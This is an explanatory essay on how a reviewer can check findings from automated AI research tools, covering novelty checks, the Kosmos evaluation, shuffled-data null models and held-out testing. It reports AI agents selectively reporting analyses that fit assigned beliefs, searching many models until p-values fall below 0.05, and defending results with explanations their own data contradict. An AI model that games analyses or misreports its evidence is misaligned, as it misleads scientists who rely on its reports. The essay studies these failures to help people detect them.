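Many AI systems that propose research ideas automatically check whether each idea is new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven of these checks. They disguised recent machine-learning papers as 380 new proposals and gave each check a small set of earlier papers that included the original, so a good check should reject the proposal. They then removed the original from the set, so a good check should accept it. They also used 400 AI-generated ideas that were new at the time but that researchers later pursued at least in part.

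One check rejected all 380 disguised papers, but it also rejected 359 of them after the original was removed, and 96% of the ideas that researchers later pursued. Its "not new" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 (380/359), so a reviewer learns almost nothing from it. Another check, ScholarEval, accepted everything. The best of the seven, from the CoI-Agent system, rejected 368 of the disguised papers and only 3.8% of the ideas researchers later pursued.

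Liu, Zhao and colleagues also built a check, ClaimNov, which separately compares each part of a proposal with earlier work. It rejected 367 of the disguised papers and 1.5% of the later ideas, which isn't clearly better than CoI-Agent's result. It did better on new ideas to which the researchers had added one published contribution, accepting 91 of 100 while CoI-Agent accepted 76. Judging the parts separately makes sense because most good papers combine something new with a lot of existing work.

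The results are limited to proposals about AI research, and in most of the checks the language model that wrote the proposals also judged them. The researchers also chose the decision rule for some of the systems, including ScholarEval. But the most important limit for a reviewer is that each check was given the original paper and didn't have to find it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has already published an idea. A judge accepts 95% of new ideas and only 3% of old ones when it is given the earlier paper, which is close to ClaimNov's performance. If the search always finds that paper, an idea judged new has about a 97% chance of being new. That chance falls to about 86% if the search finds the paper 87% of the time, and to about 62% if it finds the paper 39% of the time, the average share of studies that the chatbots found in the Cochrane test. At that rate, improving the judge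 would hardly help, because the search misses most of the papers that would change the verdict.

A search of published work can't settle a dispute over unpublished work. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

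Both accounts could be partly true. A laboratory may already know about an enzyme system that isn't in the literature, and "helped discover" doesn't specify what Claude contributed. A referee would need the group's dated laboratory records and a full record of what Claude had received before it produced the result. Those records matter for judging the result as well as for assigning credit, because Claude's conclusion isn't independent evidence for the group's findings if Claude already had them.

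## Checks on claims from automated data analysis

The biologist's report also contains a new analysis of a public genetic dataset, which she can't verify by checking the report's dozen citations. She has the code, but to decide what to check, she needs to know where such analyses usually go wrong. The November 2025 evaluation of Kosmos is a good place to start because it judged analyses, literature statements and interpretations separately.

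### What the Kosmos evaluation measured

Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos, ran the evaluation itself. The 102 statements came from three reports, which Mitchener and colleagues call representative without explaining how they chose them. The experts marked each statement "supported" or "refuted", but their task depended on the type of statement. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

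| Type of statement | What the expert had to do | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Try to reproduce it with a new analysis of the same dataset | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Look for support in published work | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Decide whether it was a reasonable inference from the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

The experts didn't see the tool's code, so they couldn't simply repeat its mistakes. They could answer "unsure". If the statement itself made them unsure, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it or supplied more information, then asked for a definite verdict. Some statements were therefore clearer when the experts judged them than in the reports.

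For a data analysis, "refuted" meant that the expert got a different result. In one example, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in mice, but the expert found a weak one that wasn't statistically significant. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals. The biologist could easily face the same kind of error.

An interpretation counted as refuted if it wasn't a reasonable inference, whether or not it was true. One expert rejected Kosmos's explanation of a small change in the brain fats of chilled mice largely because the report contained too little information to support it. A "supported" interpretation could also be false, because experts were instructed to assume the results behind it were correct and not to analyse any data.

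The 57.9% is therefore not the share of Kosmos's conclusions that are true. Suppose a conclusion needs one correct analysis, one correct statement from the literature and a reasonable inference from the two. If errors at each step are independent, all three hold about 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). The rates are also uncertain because they are based on so few statements. The 95% confidence intervals are about 36% to 77% for interpretations and 74% to 92% for data analyses, and they should be wider because statements from one report share a dataset.

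Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five of them would be wrong, and a reviewer can't tell from the rate whether the main conclusion depends on one of those five.

### Why interpretation is the weakest step

If patients with a disease have more of a protein, the protein may cause the disease, the disease may raise the protein, or something else may cause both. A tool can calculate the difference correctly even if the data don't show which explanation is true, but writing "causes" commits it to one of them. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos explains results badly because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluators also found that it made excessively strong claims.

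An explanation can even contradict the data the tool has just produced. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked AI agents whether a simulated light detector in ice could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light arrived. He did 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, five under each of four sets of instructions, and four runs with each of two Gemini 2.5 models. In 4 of the 20 Claude runs and 3 of the 8 Gemini runs, the agent got a result that held under the conditions it had tested, but defended that result with an explanation that its own data contradicted or a general rule that failed under other conditions.

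Three Claude agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They had measured the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. When the particles passed 10 metres from the detector, that share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the length of the event, so most of the others fell into its first quarter. In the first nanosecond, muons had the larger share, 37% against 17%. At 25 metres, the agents' measure no longer distinguished electrons from muons.

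Some agents received a false hint about which particle produced more early light. All five Claude agents rejected it because their data showed the opposite. One of them then defended its preferred measure by claiming that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. A reviewer who sees a tool correct one error shouldn't assume that it has checked everything else as carefully.

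The study is small and covers one simulated experiment, and Eulig classified all the runs himself. It shows that this failure happens, but not how often. All five Claude agents did the analysis correctly when told which measure to use, so they had more trouble choosing and explaining a measure than calculating it.

Eulig suggests using a tool's explanation to make a prediction about conditions the tool didn't use to support it, then testing that prediction. This exposed four of the seven bad explanations. The other three needed a comparison with a better measure that was already known. He designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is little evidence of how well they would work on new cases. A wrong explanation can also pass if its predictions happen to be right.

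The biologist could use the same approach. If the protein damages tissue long before symptoms appear, as the report says, people who inherit higher levels of it should show more damage even before they have symptoms.

### Many analyses and one report

An average Kosmos run includes 166 data-analysis tasks. If each task ran one test and none of the tested effects were real, a 5% false-positive rate would still produce about eight significant results.

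Suppose a tool tests 200 possible causes of a disease, of which 10 are real. It detects 8 of the real causes. It also gets a significant result for about 5% of the other 190, which is 9 or 10. More than half of its findings are therefore false, even though its calculations are all correct. If the report describes only the significant results, a reader can't tell that about 180 other tests found nothing.

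Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. In the SOD2 analysis, Kosmos accepted a protein only if its p-value was below 0.0000352, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests, about 1,420. The correction covers all the proteins in that analysis, but not other analyses that Kosmos could have run and reported instead.

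A tool can also analyse one question in many ways and report only the most striking answer. If it tries 20 independent analyses of a link that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. Even if the tool always reported a link that did exist, its report would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a 1% prior to only about 1.6%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which makes the problem smaller, but the reviewer still needs to know how many the tool tried.

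In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The agents' first models gave nearly identical results. Over ten rounds, agents with opposing beliefs tried increasingly different models and then tended to report ones that fitted their beliefs. When a simple model showed a negative effect of immigration, an agent with anti-immigration instructions accepted the result, while one with pro-immigration instructions attributed it to differences between countries and added adjustments.

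Reviewing the methods didn't solve the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses. Most human reviewers agreed on 31 of the 40 analyses they examined. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who wanted a particular answer could easily afford to keep trying.

Miao and colleagues gave the agents beliefs and told them to try 100 models, so the study doesn't show how often research tools do this on their own. Other evidence is mixed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites research in which AI systems frequently searched for significant results without human direction. Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which ordinary instructions changed results only modestly, though explicit prompting could inflate estimates.

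People can add another layer of selection. For a Kosmos discovery about Alzheimer's disease, researchers compared reports from the 8th and 35th cycles of a run. They preferred the discoveries from the 8th cycle because those formed a more cohesive narrative. They wrote new titles and summaries for these discoveries, then had Kosmos generate a final report using all 35 cycles. Choosing the more cohesive narrative may have made the report easier to read, but false findings can also form a cohesive narrative. A reviewer should ask for the full log of the run and any earlier reports.

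### Checking the code and the data

Rerunning the code is the easiest check. It can reveal a missing file, a number that the code never produced, or a result that changes with the random numbers the code uses. But it won't expose a mistake in the code itself, because the same code will repeat the mistake.

Asking the tool to repeat the analysis is only slightly better. For two discoveries, Mitchener and colleagues gave Edison's data-analysis agent the original dataset and Kosmos's claim, and asked it to test each claim five times. All ten runs supported Kosmos's claims. The agent could write new code each time, but it was the same kind of agent that had done the original analysis, and its instructions included the expected answer.

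Tracing the data takes longer but catches more errors. The reviewer follows the records from the original file to the final result, counts how many remain after each step, and asks why the others were removed. She also picks a few patients and confirms that their measurements are still attached to the right people. This could catch the mixed-up mouse values or an exclusion that removes unfavorable results, but it can't catch a laboratory error that predates the original file.

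The reviewer should also read the instructions given to the tool. In a study of solar cells, researchers told Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one measure of performance and that it should use their values if its own differed. The warning was sensible, but a reader who saw only the correct values in the report wouldn't know that Kosmos had trouble calculating them.

Someone can also write new code for the same analysis without looking at the tool's code. The experts who evaluated Kosmos did this for its data-analysis statements. It catches most programming errors, but it won't catch errors in the data, and it may repeat a bad choice of method. Kosmos's analysis of connections between neurons used a software package with known faults, which produced some impossible values. New code that called the same package could produce them again.

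### Data with a known answer

A null model is data constructed so that the effect is absent. The biologist could make one by shuffling the disease labels in the genetic dataset, which removes any connection between the labels and people's genes, and then run the tool on the shuffled data. Any link the tool reports between genes and disease must be false.

The reviewer needs to repeat the tool's whole search on shuffled data, not just its final analysis. If the tool tried 100 models on the real data and chose the best, it must be able to do the same on the shuffled data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled their data to break any link between immigration and welfare attitudes, agents with opposing beliefs still reported opposite effects, although the gap between them shrank from 0.020 to 0.008.

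This check gives the biologist one of the numbers she lacked when she tried to weigh the report. If the tool reports a link in 20 of 100 shuffled datasets, its false-claim rate on such data is about 20%, so the likelihood ratio for its report is at most about 5. If it reports a link in none of them, she can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 3%. At the price per run that Miao and colleagues report, 100 runs would cost $168.

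Shuffling can't show whether a real association in the data is causal. Suppose smokers have more of the protein and smoking causes the disease. The protein and the disease would then be associated, and shuffling would remove that association just as it would remove a causal one. The tool would therefore pass the test even if it wrongly concluded that the protein causes the disease.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used shuffled data to test an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets. The agent answered a yes/no question about each dataset on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran it 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on shuffled versions, while varying details such as the wording of the question. A "yes" was well supported if the average score on the real data was reliably above 50 and the scores overlapped little with those from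 shuffled data. They measured the overlap as

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

where each *f* describes how often the agent gave each score. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of scores are completely separate, and 1 means that they are identical. They set the limit at 0.2.

Five datasets passed both tests. Five failed both, with average scores below 50. The remaining dataset, on schools, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent leaned towards "yes" without clearly distinguishing the real data from noise. "No" may well have been the correct answer for most of these six failures, but a single run could still have returned "yes", and the agent's stated confidence poorly predicted whether other runs would support its conclusion.

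Rewolinski and colleagues also planted effects of known strength in the data. The agent's scores generally rose as the effects got stronger. The scores dropped in two datasets, but only because the questions were about an effect in the opposite direction from the planted one.

Planting an effect in the data tests whether a tool would detect it, which is especially useful when the tool reports no effect. But a tool that detects a simple planted effect may still miss a real one that appears only in some patients.

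### Three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos generated about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and compared its result with those from thousands of randomly chosen genes or groups of genes. If random genes do just as well, the result is not specific to the genes Kosmos chose.

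The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a gene that helps control the response to DNA damage. The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly radiation turned other groups of genes down or up in breast cancer cells. The third was that the average activity of 12 genes would predict whether prostate cancer returned after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

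| Claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% of 10,000 five-gene groups |
| OGT predicts how far radiation turns genes down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% of 10,000 genes |
| CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns genes up | The same 16 | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% of 10,000 genes |
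| 12 genes predict which patients relapse sooner | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% of 5,000 twelve-gene groups |
| The same 12 genes have a large effect on relapse | The same 248 | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% of the same groups |

Nusrat and Nusrat called the p53 claim false, the CDO1 claim well supported, and the 12-gene claim plausible but uncertain. They found no good support for the OGT claim.

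The p53 verdict is too strong. The correlation went in the wrong direction, but it came from only four cell lines. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of those give a perfect correlation in one direction or the other. Even a perfect correlation would therefore arise by chance one time in 12, which isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The test doesn't support the claim, but it couldn't have given much support even if the claim were true.

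The CDO1 verdict may be too generous. Kosmos proposed the gene after analysing the same 16 cell lines that Nusrat and Nusrat used to test it. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes (0.39%) did as well as CDO1, so a search through thousands of genes would probably find one this good by chance. If Kosmos picked CDO1 that way, the gene should be compared with the best one from a similar search on shuffled data. If Kosmos chose it from the literature before looking at the correlations, the 0.39% is much stronger evidence. Testing CDO1 on other cell lines would avoid the problem.

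For the 12-gene claim, concordance is the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher risk score relapsed first, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Kosmos's genes beat most random groups of genes on concordance, but many random groups had hazard ratios just as large. An ordinary test gave the hazard ratio a p-value of 0.007, which would have looked convincing by itself. That test only checked for any relationship between the 12 genes and relapse, and the comparison with random groups showed that many other genes were related to relapse too. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the score may mostly reflect how fast the cancer cells were dividing.

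They acknowledge that reusing Kosmos's datasets is a limitation and that their tests can't establish causes. Three hypotheses are also far too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right.

### Other analyses, other data and new experiments

A reviewer can check whether a result depends on one questionable decision by varying the choices on which competent analysts might reasonably differ, such as which patients to include or what to adjust for. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. They estimate it by having AI agents carry out and record many analyses. When they applied it to human teams' studies of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5%.

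A low m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst made unusual choices, but not proof that those choices were wrong. An analyst might get an unusual result because they alone noticed a serious problem with the data. A result that holds in every variation of the analysis can also be wrong if all the variations use the same bad measurements.

Testing on held-out data guards against selection more directly. The researcher sets aside some of the data before the tool sees any of it, lets the tool choose its claim from the rest, and then tests only that claim on the held-out data. In the example with 200 possible causes, the tool found 8 real ones and between 9 and 10 false ones. If tests on the held-out data confirm 80% of the real causes and 5% of the false ones, about 93% of the confirmed causes will be real.

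The held-out data must stay hidden from the tool. If the tool receives the result of a failed test and then tries another claim on the same data, those data become part of the search. A public dataset is a poor choice if its results may have been in the language model's training data. Writing down the analysis plan in advance has a similar weakness. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that a researcher can run and revise an analysis with any available model before writing the plan.

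Held-out patients from the same study also share its flaws. If a laboratory used a faulty test on everyone, the held-out data will contain the same error as the rest, so data from another group provide a better check. Mitchener and colleagues tested a claim about ageing brain cells on mouse data that a different group had collected. All five runs of their agent supported the claim, although the changes were smaller. Because they used the same agent again, this was a better check on the original measurements than on the agent's method of analysis.

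*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that data-analysis agents have no direct access to experiments and can produce claims faster than scientists can verify them. A new experiment can test a claimed cause by changing it. It doesn't depend on the agent's code or data, but it can have faults of its own.

### Whether newer tools are more accurate

Nobody appears to have repeated the Kosmos evaluation with a newer tool. Later studies suggest that agents have become better at carrying out analyses, but they don't show a similar improvement in how often the agents' conclusions are true.

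In *Inference after coding agents* (November 2026), AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of agents' analyses methodologically sound, compared with 86% in Miao's study. The tasks and reviewers differed, so the gap doesn't measure progress precisely. The p-values in the November paper also bunched just below 0.05, mostly because agents had searched through different versions of the analysis. A tool can therefore get better at writing defensible analyses and still select the ones that look most interesting.

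*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) has more encouraging results. For each of 20 published papers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a report on the paper's research question. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the 39 reports that could be compared with the papers and found none that contradicted a paper's central conclusion. But it had written about half of those reports itself, and not contradicting a paper is an easier standard than being right. The models might also have already known some of the published results.

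Other tests found many errors. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) gave AI systems research tasks in simulated laboratories where the truth was known. Of 126 reports, 43 were correct and 69 were plausible but wrong. The sample deliberately included more failed runs than successful ones, so these counts don't give an overall error rate. In *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026), human experts reviewed 60 AI-generated claims about brain scans and thought most needed revision. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents may make subtle errors even when given a well-defined hypothesis to test.

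A reviewer in late 2026 can therefore expect fewer obvious mistakes in the code than a reviewer of Kosmos could a year earlier, but she has less reason to relax about how the report interprets its results or which analyses it leaves out.

### What would answer the biologist's null results

If the biologist reruns the notebook and gets the same numbers, she learns only that the code ran as reported. Tracing the data, writing new code and shuffling the labels could make the genetic association more credible, but none of them would explain her null results.

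Finding the same association in a second group of people would be new evidence against the reviewer's view. It still wouldn't prove that the protein causes the disease, because a genetic variant that raises the protein's level might also affect a neighbouring gene that does. She would have to weigh the association against her experiments, which would be as reliable as before.

Given her null results, she should check her own experiments, for example by measuring the related protein in the mice's stored tissue and confirming that her antibody binds to the right protein. She could also measure the protein in samples taken years before people became ill. She can do all of this without the tool, and each check could weaken her null results even if the tool's report turned out to be worthless.

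If the related protein had increased, the best next experiment would be to remove both proteins from mice. In the earlier example, learning that a substitute protein would probably have hidden the effect raised the claim's probability from 2.6% to about 17%. Suppose the new experiment would show an effect 90% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. A positive result would raise the probability from 17% to about 79%. If she had never explained the first null result, the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability from 2.6% to only about 32%.

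She would also need mice that lacked only the related protein. If they became just as ill, the result would point to that protein rather than the one in the report.
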